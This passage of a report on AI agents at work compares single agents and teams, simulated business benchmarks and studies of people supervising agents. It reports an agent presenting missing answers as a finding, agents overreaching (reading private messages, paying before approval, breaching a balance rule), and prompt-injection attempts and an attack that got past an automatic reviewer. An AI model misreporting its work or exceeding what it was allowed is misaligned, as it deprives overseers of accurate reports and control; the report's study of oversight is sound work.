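| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 | 0.49 |

The framework limited the steps in each run of an agent but not the number of runs a team could start, so token use depended on each team's design. ChatEval and LLM-Debate used more tokens than the single agent and still did worse, so they offered no advantage on these tasks. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used less than half as many tokens as the single agent and might have done better with more. EvoAgent, which adjusts its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent in all three runs but used 27 percent more tokens. About two-thirds of its 3.0-point lead came from one set of reasoning puzzles, and without that set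 the lead would be about 1.2 points.

The ranking also changed with the task. ChatEval scored 85 percent on following detailed instructions, against 63 for the single agent, but 4 percent on competition mathematics, against 49. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, file inspection and other tools, Jarvis solved 77 and used fewer tokens than the single agent, which solved 62. EvoAgent solved only 60 and used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent. When Fu and colleagues repeated the GAIA test with another model, Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than one agent. The researchers ran each GAIA test only once, so Jarvis's lead of 15 tasks could partly be luck.

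In a separate trial, an agent system running in Claude Code's harness, also with GPT-4.1, solved 110 of the same 165 tasks with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. It created helper agents when a task seemed to need them. Its step limits and other settings differed too, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Still, the 48-task gap between the two harnesses is larger than any gap between the single agent and a team inside BenchAgent. A company with disappointing results may gain more from a better harness than from more agents.

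### How much of Anthropic's gain was extra computing?

The best-known result in favor of teams comes from Anthropic, which sells the system it tested. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the research feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant, which uses a centralized team whose subagents search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

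Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

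That explanation makes extra computing the main cause of the gain but doesn't quantify its share. The 80 percent is a correlation from a different test, so it doesn't show how much of the 90.2 percent would remain if a single agent had four times its usual computing. Anthropic compared the team only with an ordinary single agent. A single agent may have wasted some of the extra computing, because its context would have filled up with pages about the first companies before it reached the last ones. A fairer comparison would use several separate runs, each with its own list of companies, and merge the results with ordinary code. If that did as well as the team, dividing the list would be enough to produce the gain, and the agents wouldn't need to talk to each other.

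Using several agents can also save time. Anthropic found that running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions. A single agent that takes one step at a time can't match that speed by using more tokens.

Anthropic gave the lead role to the stronger model. Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements on web-search tasks, and in each of three pairs, the team with the stronger model as subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than the team with it as lead. With 100 tasks per team, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the intuition that the lead needs the best model.

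### Results from 2026

More recent figures from Anthropic show a much smaller advantage for teams on a test that single agents now handle well. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report on the model, gives corrected BrowseComp scores of 83.7 percent for the best single agent and 86.6 percent for a team, which means the team made about a sixth fewer errors. The earlier 90.2 percent figure comes from a different test, so comparing the two doesn't show a decline, but a narrow gap at a high score fits the idea of falling returns.

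Teams of agents still use more tokens than single agents. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports that Anthropic now estimates they use 3 to 10 times as many for equivalent tasks and warns that most developers don't need a team. Two weeks after that report, Anthropic and OpenAI both released products for managing teams of agents. Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* (2026) reports that no independent evaluation had confirmed their advantage at the time.

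One way to reduce token use is to form a team only when a task turns out to need one. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a system that starts as a single agent and adds others as the goal requires. On command-line tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it used about 50,000 tokens per task, compared with 105,000 to 170,000 for other team designs. The comparison includes only tasks that both systems solved, so it doesn't show whether the system saves tokens on the hardest tasks.

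Dividing a long job can also help, despite the losses on PlanCraft. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a task of a million steps without an error by giving each step to a separate call. A single agent with even a 0.01 percent chance of error per step would almost certainly make a mistake over that many steps. The way the work was divided may explain the different results. A job can be split into a million pieces when each piece is small and complete in itself. The PlanCraft teams divided a three-step job by role, so each agent held a fragment that was useless without the others.

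### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in agent teams, in three groups: faulty specification, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. The experiments above contain examples of all three.

A faulty specification doesn't clearly define an agent's part of the job. Anthropic's lead agent at first gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions. To fix these problems, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and limits on its task. Anthropic also added rules to the prompts for how many agents and tool calls to use. Under these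 rules, a simple fact-finding task uses one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, and only complex research uses more than ten subagents.

Misaligned agents may each hold part of the answer and never put the parts together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a choice among four candidates. Five agents all saw four criteria that favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favored the right one. An agent with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. When the five agents debated, they chose correctly only 18.2 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6 percent of cases. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a current model would probably share more. But many companies divide their evidence this way, with orders in one department and deliveries in another, and the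 result is a reason not to assume that agents will share what they know.

More channels between agents can also mean more misunderstandings. Kim and colleagues attributed 1.8 percent of errors in centralized teams to coordination, compared with 12.4 percent in hybrid teams.

Faulty verification can lead a team to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues tracked ChatEval's answers to 371 arithmetic problems from the first expert's response to the final output. The team changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 36 cases and a wrong answer to a correct one in 6, so it would have scored higher by stopping after the first expert. Tran and Kiela found the same fault in 23 of the 124 questions that only their single agent got right. In each of the 23, the team wrote down the correct answer but then gave a different one.

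Checking can reduce errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, an orchestrator reduced the errors in which agents overlooked an established fact to 8.3 percent, from 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Because checking can also introduce errors, a company considering a checking agent could first count how many right answers it spoils as well as how many wrong ones it corrects.

### A disputed invoice and a market search

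For the $4,800 invoice, these results favor a single agent. The case needs only a handful of lookups, each chosen based on what the earlier ones found, and all the documents fit easily into one context. Three agents might save a few seconds, but they could lose a detail when passing information to each other. A company can check this on past disputes. If one agent resolves 80 percent of them correctly, a team is unlikely to help. If it resolves 30 percent, a team might help, but a missing document or a poor tool is easier to fix and worth ruling out first. A backlog of 500 disputes doesn't require a team either, because the company can run the same agent separately on each invoice.

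A broad market search is better suited to a team. Suppose the purchasing manager wants a list of every European supplier of a certain kind of packaging, with prices, minimum orders and delivery times. The search in each country doesn't depend on the others, the web pages would overflow a single context, and each subagent can return a few short rows. This task resembles the financial questions and the list of board members, on which teams did best. The lead agent should assign each subagent its own countries, so that no two search the same one, and specify the columns.

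At Anthropic's ratio, a search that costs $2 with one agent would cost about $7.50 with a team. Before paying for a team regularly, the manager could spend the same $7.50 on separate single-agent searches, one for each group of countries, and merge the lists with ordinary code. The team is worth using if it finds enough genuine suppliers missing from the merged list, or removes enough false ones, to justify the more complicated system.

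## Tests of agents on simulated business tasks

A company that has chosen a single agent to handle its disputed invoices still needs to know how often the agent will get them right. Testing it on the live ledger could cause real payment errors, so researchers build simulated businesses. They fill a database with invented customers, emails and accounts, give an agent tools to work with, and check the records afterwards. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the data. In four such tests from 2026, the best agent in each scored between 64 and 98 percent.

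### Routine office work

The highest score comes from WorkBench. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, reran this test in June 2026, two years after first publishing it with four colleagues. The simulated office has a calendar of 300 events, an inbox of 500 emails, records of 200 customers, a project board and website statistics. An agent gets 26 tools and up to 20 steps for each of 690 tasks. In one task, it has to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a half-hour meeting at the earliest free time the next day. A program then compares the final state of the records with the correct one, so the agent can use any method and fix its own mistakes.

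In March 2024 the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43 percent of the tasks. In 26 percent it did something harmful, such as sending an email to the wrong person. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent and did something harmful in 1.9 percent.

The table shows GPT-4's original result and five of the 24 models that Styles and Miller tested in 2026. The costs are upper estimates because they exclude providers' discounts for repeated text.

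| Model | Completed | Failed harmlessly | Did harm | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 43% | 31% | 26% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% | $0.355 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% | $0.076 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | $0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.2% | 3.0% | 12.8% | $0.017 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 7.9% | 21.4% | $0.003 |

In Styles and Miller's results, Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and did damage in about 13 of them, whereas fewer than half of GPT-4's failures did any damage. These figures suggest that failures have become rare but that most of them now leave a company something to repair. Styles and Miller conclude instead that the strongest agents fail almost entirely in harmless ways. They also report that capability and safety improve together. That is partly arithmetic, because a completed task can't count as harmful. An agent that completes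 97.7 percent of tasks can therefore do harm in at most 2.3 percent.

The headline figures also overstate the improvement since 2024. GPT-4 originally ran in an older harness that had to extract tool calls from free text, and many runs failed because the model got the format wrong. Styles and Miller also corrected tasks that were unfair to agents. For example, one told the agent to push a meeting back by two hours, which would have broken the task's own rule against meetings after 6 p.m., and agents were marked wrong for refusing. The corrections affected 8 to 14 percent of the tasks. GPT-4 scored 49 percent on the old version and 57 percent on the corrected one when Styles and Miller reran it, so 57 is the fairer figure to compare with 97.7. Even on that basis, the failure rate fell from 43 percent to about 2 percent.

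The tasks and their answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and Styles and Miller cannot tell how much of a score comes from memorization rather than skill. They also call the scores an optimistic estimate for real offices, where an inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam, and they have no correction for that either.

The remaining mistakes would be easy for a busy person to overlook. One model booked the meeting even though Dmitri had no overdue tasks, only two unfinished ones due that day. Many of the search tools return at most five results, and a model that received exactly five assumed there were no more. An accounts agent that made the same assumption about a supplier's emails could miss the one in which the buyer refused the delivery charge.

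### A correct balance and a broken rule

A check of the final records can miss serious faults in payment work. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, rebuilt procedures from a large payments company as 50 simulated tasks. An agent has to find the rules that apply among 789 documents, some of them out of date or written for other products, and the right tools among 601. A language model plays the customer, who supplies facts when the agent asks and approves or refuses payments. A run succeeds only if it meets three conditions together:

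success = G ∧ P ∧ F

G means the agent achieved what the customer requested. P means it followed the required process throughout, for example by getting approval before paying. F means it left protected records alone and caused no forbidden side effects. The sign ∧ means "and", so a good result on one condition can't make up for a failure on another.

One task shows why the process needs its own check. A customer's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The customer owes an accountant $60 immediately and another $40 within two simulated minutes, and some money is due to come in. One agent handled it like this:

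| Minute | Event | Balance | At least $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Account opens the task | $60.00 | Yes |
| 0 | Agent pays the first $60 | $0.00 | No |
| 1 | An $18.66 refund arrives and the agent posts a $50 adjustment | $68.66 | Yes |
| 2 | Agent pays the remaining $40 | $28.66 | Yes |

This run would pass a check of the final state, because the accountant received both payments on time and the account ended with more than $20. But the customer's rule required a balance of at least $20 at every moment, and the balance fell to zero during the run. The payment tool accepted the $60, and the later refund could not undo the breach. If another bill had come due during that minute, the account could not have covered it. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that every task has at least one solution that meets all three conditions, so the agent could have avoided the breach.

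The disputed invoice has the same problem. An agent that pays $4,800 and later recovers $500 from the supplier leaves the correct $4,300 in the ledger, but it made a payment that nobody approved.

The table shows results for four of the ten models. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 once per task and the others three times.

| Model | Reached the goal | Followed the process | Met all three conditions | Succeeded in all three runs |
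|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 92.0% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 10.0% |

Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence that it performs better, because the test had only 50 tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 32 of them, which gives a 95 percent interval for its success rate of about 50 to 76 percent.

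The process check had little effect on the scores of these two models. Claude Opus 5 never reached a goal by an invalid route, and GPT-6 Sol did so in about 5 of 97 cases. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, did so in 14 of 63. In eight of those 14, the agent tried to act before it had approval, but the tool refused, so no money moved. In four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the balance did fall below the required reserve. A company that uses a cheaper model therefore has more reason to record every intermediate step.

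GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on 20 of the 50 tasks. About a third of its successes (32 of 92) came on tasks that it also failed at least once. One good trial run is weak evidence that an agent can do a job reliably, so a company that tests an agent on past disputes should run each one several times.

### What goes wrong in the payment tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested how much missing information holds an agent back. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 43.3 percent of the time under normal conditions, 50.0 percent when it received the applicable documents at the start, and 70.0 percent when the customer instead disclosed every relevant fact in the first message. Asking the right questions and keeping track of the answers was therefore a bigger obstacle than finding the rules. This experiment covers one mid-ranking model, but a clerk who hands over a dispute can easily write down everything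 already known about it, including any limits on what the agent may agree to.

Even when it had all the customer's facts, the agent failed 30 percent of the time. Some tasks are hard because a sensible-looking choice uses up something the agent needs later. In one task, two suppliers must receive exactly $300 and $400, and the customer will accept at most $75 in bank charges. An earlier returned transfer has already cost $20. The agent can pay another $20 to guarantee that a payment arrives in full, but only once. If it protects the $300 payment, banks along the way deduct $35 from the $400 payment, and topping it up costs another $5. Both suppliers then have the right amount, but the charges total $80, which is over the limit.

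The agents also made many more tool calls than the work required. The researchers' own solutions average 112 tool calls per task, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191, mostly because of extra searches and lookups. Zhao and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at twice the number of calls in their own solution would have reduced the success rate from 43.3 to 26.7 percent. A company that limits an agent's steps to control costs could lose many good results if it bases the limit on how an efficient worker would do the job.

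### Which functions and structures are hard

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a study at the business software company Salesforce, tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in customer relationship management, which covers keeping customers' records and handling their requests. The systems completed between 64.3 and 83.6 percent of the tasks. Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas, with an average of 56 percent, compared with 77 percent for travel, the next hardest, and 90 percent for onboarding. All sixteen systems did worse on support than on the test as a whole.

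Tasks in the same business function can still differ widely in difficulty. Claude Opus 5 completed 93.2 percent of the payment tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench but only 64.0 percent of the tasks in BizAgentBench, which also come from a payments company. The systems averaged between two and eight tool calls per task in CRM-Agent-Bench, compared with 112 in Zhao and colleagues' solutions.

Banerjee and colleagues also found 650 runs, about a tenth of those with a checked reply, in which the agent gave the customer a correct answer but failed some other requirement. One agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. It gave the right reply and called the required tools in the required order, so only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 instead of 155, revealed the mistake. A company needs to check both the agent's actions and the final balance, because in the reserve example the final balance looked right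 and the fault was in the history.

On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems broke no prohibitions in 91.2 percent of runs but completed the task in only 66.8 percent. An agent that does nothing also breaks no prohibitions, so a company that counts only violations could mistake an unhelpful agent for a safe one.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027), released in November 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, varied the structure of the work more systematically. Each of its 420 tasks stays within one function, such as finance or procurement, and belongs to one of three levels. The invoice examples below are illustrations.

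| Level | Structure | Typical tool calls in a solution | Invoice example | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One direct request | 1 | Look up the status of order 7731 | 83.8% |
| 2 | A later step depends on an earlier result | 3 | Find who placed the order, then send that person a question | 71.8% |
| 3 | Several elements such as filtering, conditions or totals | 7 | Hold every disputed invoice whose buyer has not replied, and total the amounts | 56.6% |

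The medians cover 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface, and scores were highest at level 1 in all of them. The requests at level 3 were also much longer, so dependence between steps may not explain the whole decline. Liu and colleagues ran each combination once, with requests in Chinese and a single invented organization of 75 employees, so the scores are only a rough guide for other companies. The ranking of the levels is more likely to hold at other companies than the percentages are.

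The harness affected scores here too. When Liu and colleagues ran the same model in five harnesses, the best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 percentage points, and in one case by 15.4.

### Why 98 percent and 64 percent can both be right

BizAgentBench's payment tasks are much harder than the tasks in WorkBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 84.2 percent of WorkBench but only 39.3 percent of BizAgentBench, so the gap in scores isn't explained by different models leading the two tests. Stricter grading explains little of it, because the model reached the customer's goal by any route in only 41.3 percent of its BizAgentBench runs.

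Much of the difficulty could come from the length of the tasks, because errors compound. If errors are independent, an agent whose tool calls succeed 99.6 percent of the time would complete 98 percent of tasks that take six calls, but only 64 percent of tasks that take 112. However, the level 3 scores in OfficePrism show that tasks of about seven calls can also be hard. The payment tasks also contain outdated rules, facts that only the customer knows, and money that the agent can spend only once.

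Each score is the share of tasks an agent completed in a set written by researchers, and a company's mix of tasks may differ. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 monthly invoices are routine and an agent handles 98 percent of them correctly, while the other 100 are disputes, of which it handles 64 percent correctly. The agent would get 94.6 percent right overall, but 36 of its 54 failures would be disputes. A clerk who checked only the disputes could catch two-thirds of the failures by reviewing a tenth of the invoices.

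The $4,800 invoice takes about six steps, so it is close in length to a WorkBench task. If the company's rules on delivery charges are spread across old and new documents, BizAgentBench is probably the better guide.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, an organization that studies progress in AI, tested agents on its own work instead of a simulation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. They scored the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

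A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

An agent that scores 65 percent may have done less than 65 percent of the job. According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected every such result or sent it back for revision, and somebody still has to find the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying, and a manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

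Epoch's result comes from one small organization with unusual work. No model met the standard on the tasks tested, but Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The gap between tests is even larger for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often agents complete real projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's.

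| Model | WorkBench tasks completed | Freelance projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 6.3% |

These freelance projects have little in common with matching invoices, so the 15.8 percent result doesn't predict how agents would perform in an accounts department. But the table shows that a nearly solved test can hide large differences between models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are 1.5 points apart on WorkBench, while Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often on the freelance projects.

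### What a simulation leaves out

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for digital work, distinguishes tasks by how long the agent remains responsible and how much it has to discover for itself. Simulations tend to limit both. In most tests, the disputed invoice task would end when the agent placed the hold. In a real company, the supplier might reply two weeks later, send a credit note for the wrong amount and add the same charge to the next invoice. BizAgentBench includes late refunds and expiring deadlines, but they play out over a few simulated minutes.

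The simulated company's documents contain the rules that the agent needs, with dates and a stated scope. A real company may have agreed years ago that one supplier can always charge for delivery, and the only record may be a buyer's memory. The agent couldn't find that agreement by searching, so it would have to know whom to ask.

Mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences, and they all count the same. WorkBench counts an email to the wrong colleague and an email to a competitor as one harmful side effect each, although a real business could lose far more from the second. A company can correct for this in its own trials by weighting each failure by what it would have cost the business.

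The people in BizAgentBench are simulated too. The customer's facts stay consistent, and the customer answers when the agent asks. Zhao and colleagues tried four models as the customer, and the choice made little difference to the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B, which ranged from 30.7 to 36.0 percent. But all four followed the same scripts. A real buyer may be on holiday, misremember a telephone call or reply "fine" without reading the question. The simulated customer also has no other work waiting when it considers each payment request, so the test can't show whether a clerk near the end of a long day would have noticed that paying $60 would empty the account.

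## Experiments with people who work with and supervise agents

Researchers have run experiments that measure what people produce when working with an agent and how often they stop an agent that is about to do something it shouldn't.

### Advertisements made with a person or an agent

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report, and the pairs made 11,024 in total. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad, so a person made the final decision on each one. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants what kind of partner they had until the end, though about 95 percent of those with an agent guessed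 correctly.

People paired with an agent submitted about 5.8 ads each, 50 percent more than people paired with another person, who submitted about 3.9 each. But two people together submitted 7.6 ads, so replacing one of them with an agent halved the human labor and reduced output by about a quarter. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much the agent itself added. Some of the 50 percent gain may come from not having to agree with a colleague.

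Independent raters scored the ads on a seven-point scale. The teams with an agent scored 0.32 points higher than the human pairs on text and 0.14 points lower on images. Their texts were also more alike. This matters little to a company that needs one good ad, but a company that wants to try out ten different ideas may get ads that all repeat one idea.

People working with an agent sent 56 percent more messages than people in human pairs and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text. Those who left more of the writing to the agent submitted fewer ads, and their text was rated higher but was more uniform. Ju and Aral didn't assign anyone to delegate more or less, so the differences linked to delegation may reflect the kind of person who delegates.

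Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where the ads were shown nearly five million times. They found no overall difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. Ads with better-rated text attracted slightly more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the agents' better text raised the click rate by about 1 percent. The overall comparison is too imprecise to confirm such a small gain, since it is compatible with a range from 6 percent fewer clicks to 4 percent more. The participants made the ads in October 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so the weakness in images may no longer exist.

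### One dangerous command among routine prompts

An agent that is about to delete a database needs closer supervision than one writing advertisements, because a dull advertisement does little harm. In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic compared how well people supervise agents with how well auto mode, its automatic reviewer, does. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

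The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, only the testers, only the reviewer, or neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

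Human testers refused 15 percent of the commands the reviewer blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If they had checked every command the reviewer allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the reviewer.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people's capacity to review runs out. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the switch at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

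The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The study doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have had a perfect score. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that their approvals mattered. They also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code, data or customers at stake, so some may have reasonably assumed that nothing they approved could do damage. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11 percent of the commands through. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve dangerous actions during routine work, but much weaker evidence of how often programmers would do so when a command could delete their own work.

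Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Auto mode had little to prevent, because attempts against Claude models without a reviewer succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Willison later relayed a security researcher's report of an attack that usually got past auto mode.

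### Standing rules and the choice of "ask"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) studied people without software backgrounds supervising an agent on everyday tasks. (Ting Yan is not the Yan at Cognition who wrote about multi-agent teams.) In August 2026, 113 participants followed the agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

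Each participant used one of three designs. With per-action approval, the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions. With automatic review, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. With standing rules, the participant chose in advance "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

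| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjusting for the order of the actions, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

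The rules gave little protection because 114 of the 140 that participants set were "ask" rules, which only postpone the decision: the person can still approve the action later. The 35 participants with standing rules faced 245 overreaching actions. Their rules blocked 31 automatically, let 15 run, and sent 199 back to them as prompts, of which they approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved nine out of ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

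None of the day's tasks required the agent to read private information, so a rule of "never" would have stopped both overreaching actions in that category without interfering with any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and nothing else had changed, standing rules would have blocked 54 percent of the overreach, about as much as automatic review. But participants couldn't know the day's tasks in advance, and in the other categories "never" would also have blocked useful actions. For example, a person who chose "never" for spending money would have had no ride to the airport.

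The choice of "ask" explains why the rules added so little, but not why they did worse than asking about everything. When an overreaching action came up as a prompt, people with standing rules approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent under per-action approval. Their approval rate was highest for each of the seven actions. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases, or they may have been less careful with fewer prompts. Yan's data can't separate these explanations.

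Participants didn't always stick to their own earlier preferences either. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that they themselves had said an agent should never take. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so a company can't use its staff's sense of control to tell whether an approval system works.

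The 53.9 percent for automatic review also largely reflects participants' decisions. Yan's automatic reviewer flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants then approved 46 percent of them. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to that stricter version.

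In an accounts department, the rule "ask me before any payment" likewise leaves the decision about the $4,800 to whoever answers the prompt. A rule against paying more than the order total settles it in advance. Yan suggests narrower rules like this, based on details such as the amount or recipient, because they can settle a decision without blocking useful work.

### Why people did better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's

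With per-action approval, Yan's participants blocked 59.6 percent of overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The 46-point gap is surprising because Yan's actions were mostly milder than Anthropic's commands. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68 percent of the overreaching actions.

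Session length explains little of the gap. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. If all of them had seen the command early, the gap would have narrowed by only three or four percentage points.

The frequency of bad actions is a more promising explanation. Nearly two in five actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in an entire session. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for objects in images. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

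The effect can be larger. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse than one student alone. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell, adding people makes a wrong majority more likely. A company that adds approvers to catch rare frauds could have the same problem.

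In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. This explanation seems plausible for someone answering one routine prompt after another. But all these experiments used images, and reading a command is a different task, so they can't show how many of the 46 points come from frequency.

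The two studies also described actions differently. Yan's participants read plain sentences such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", and took about eight seconds per action. Anthropic's testers read a computer command, and to refuse it they had to understand what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. One prompt asked for permission to run a script without showing its contents, so the user could not judge it.

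Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested information separately from frequency. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, and the unsafe share was always half. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that it contains the individual invoices.

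| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
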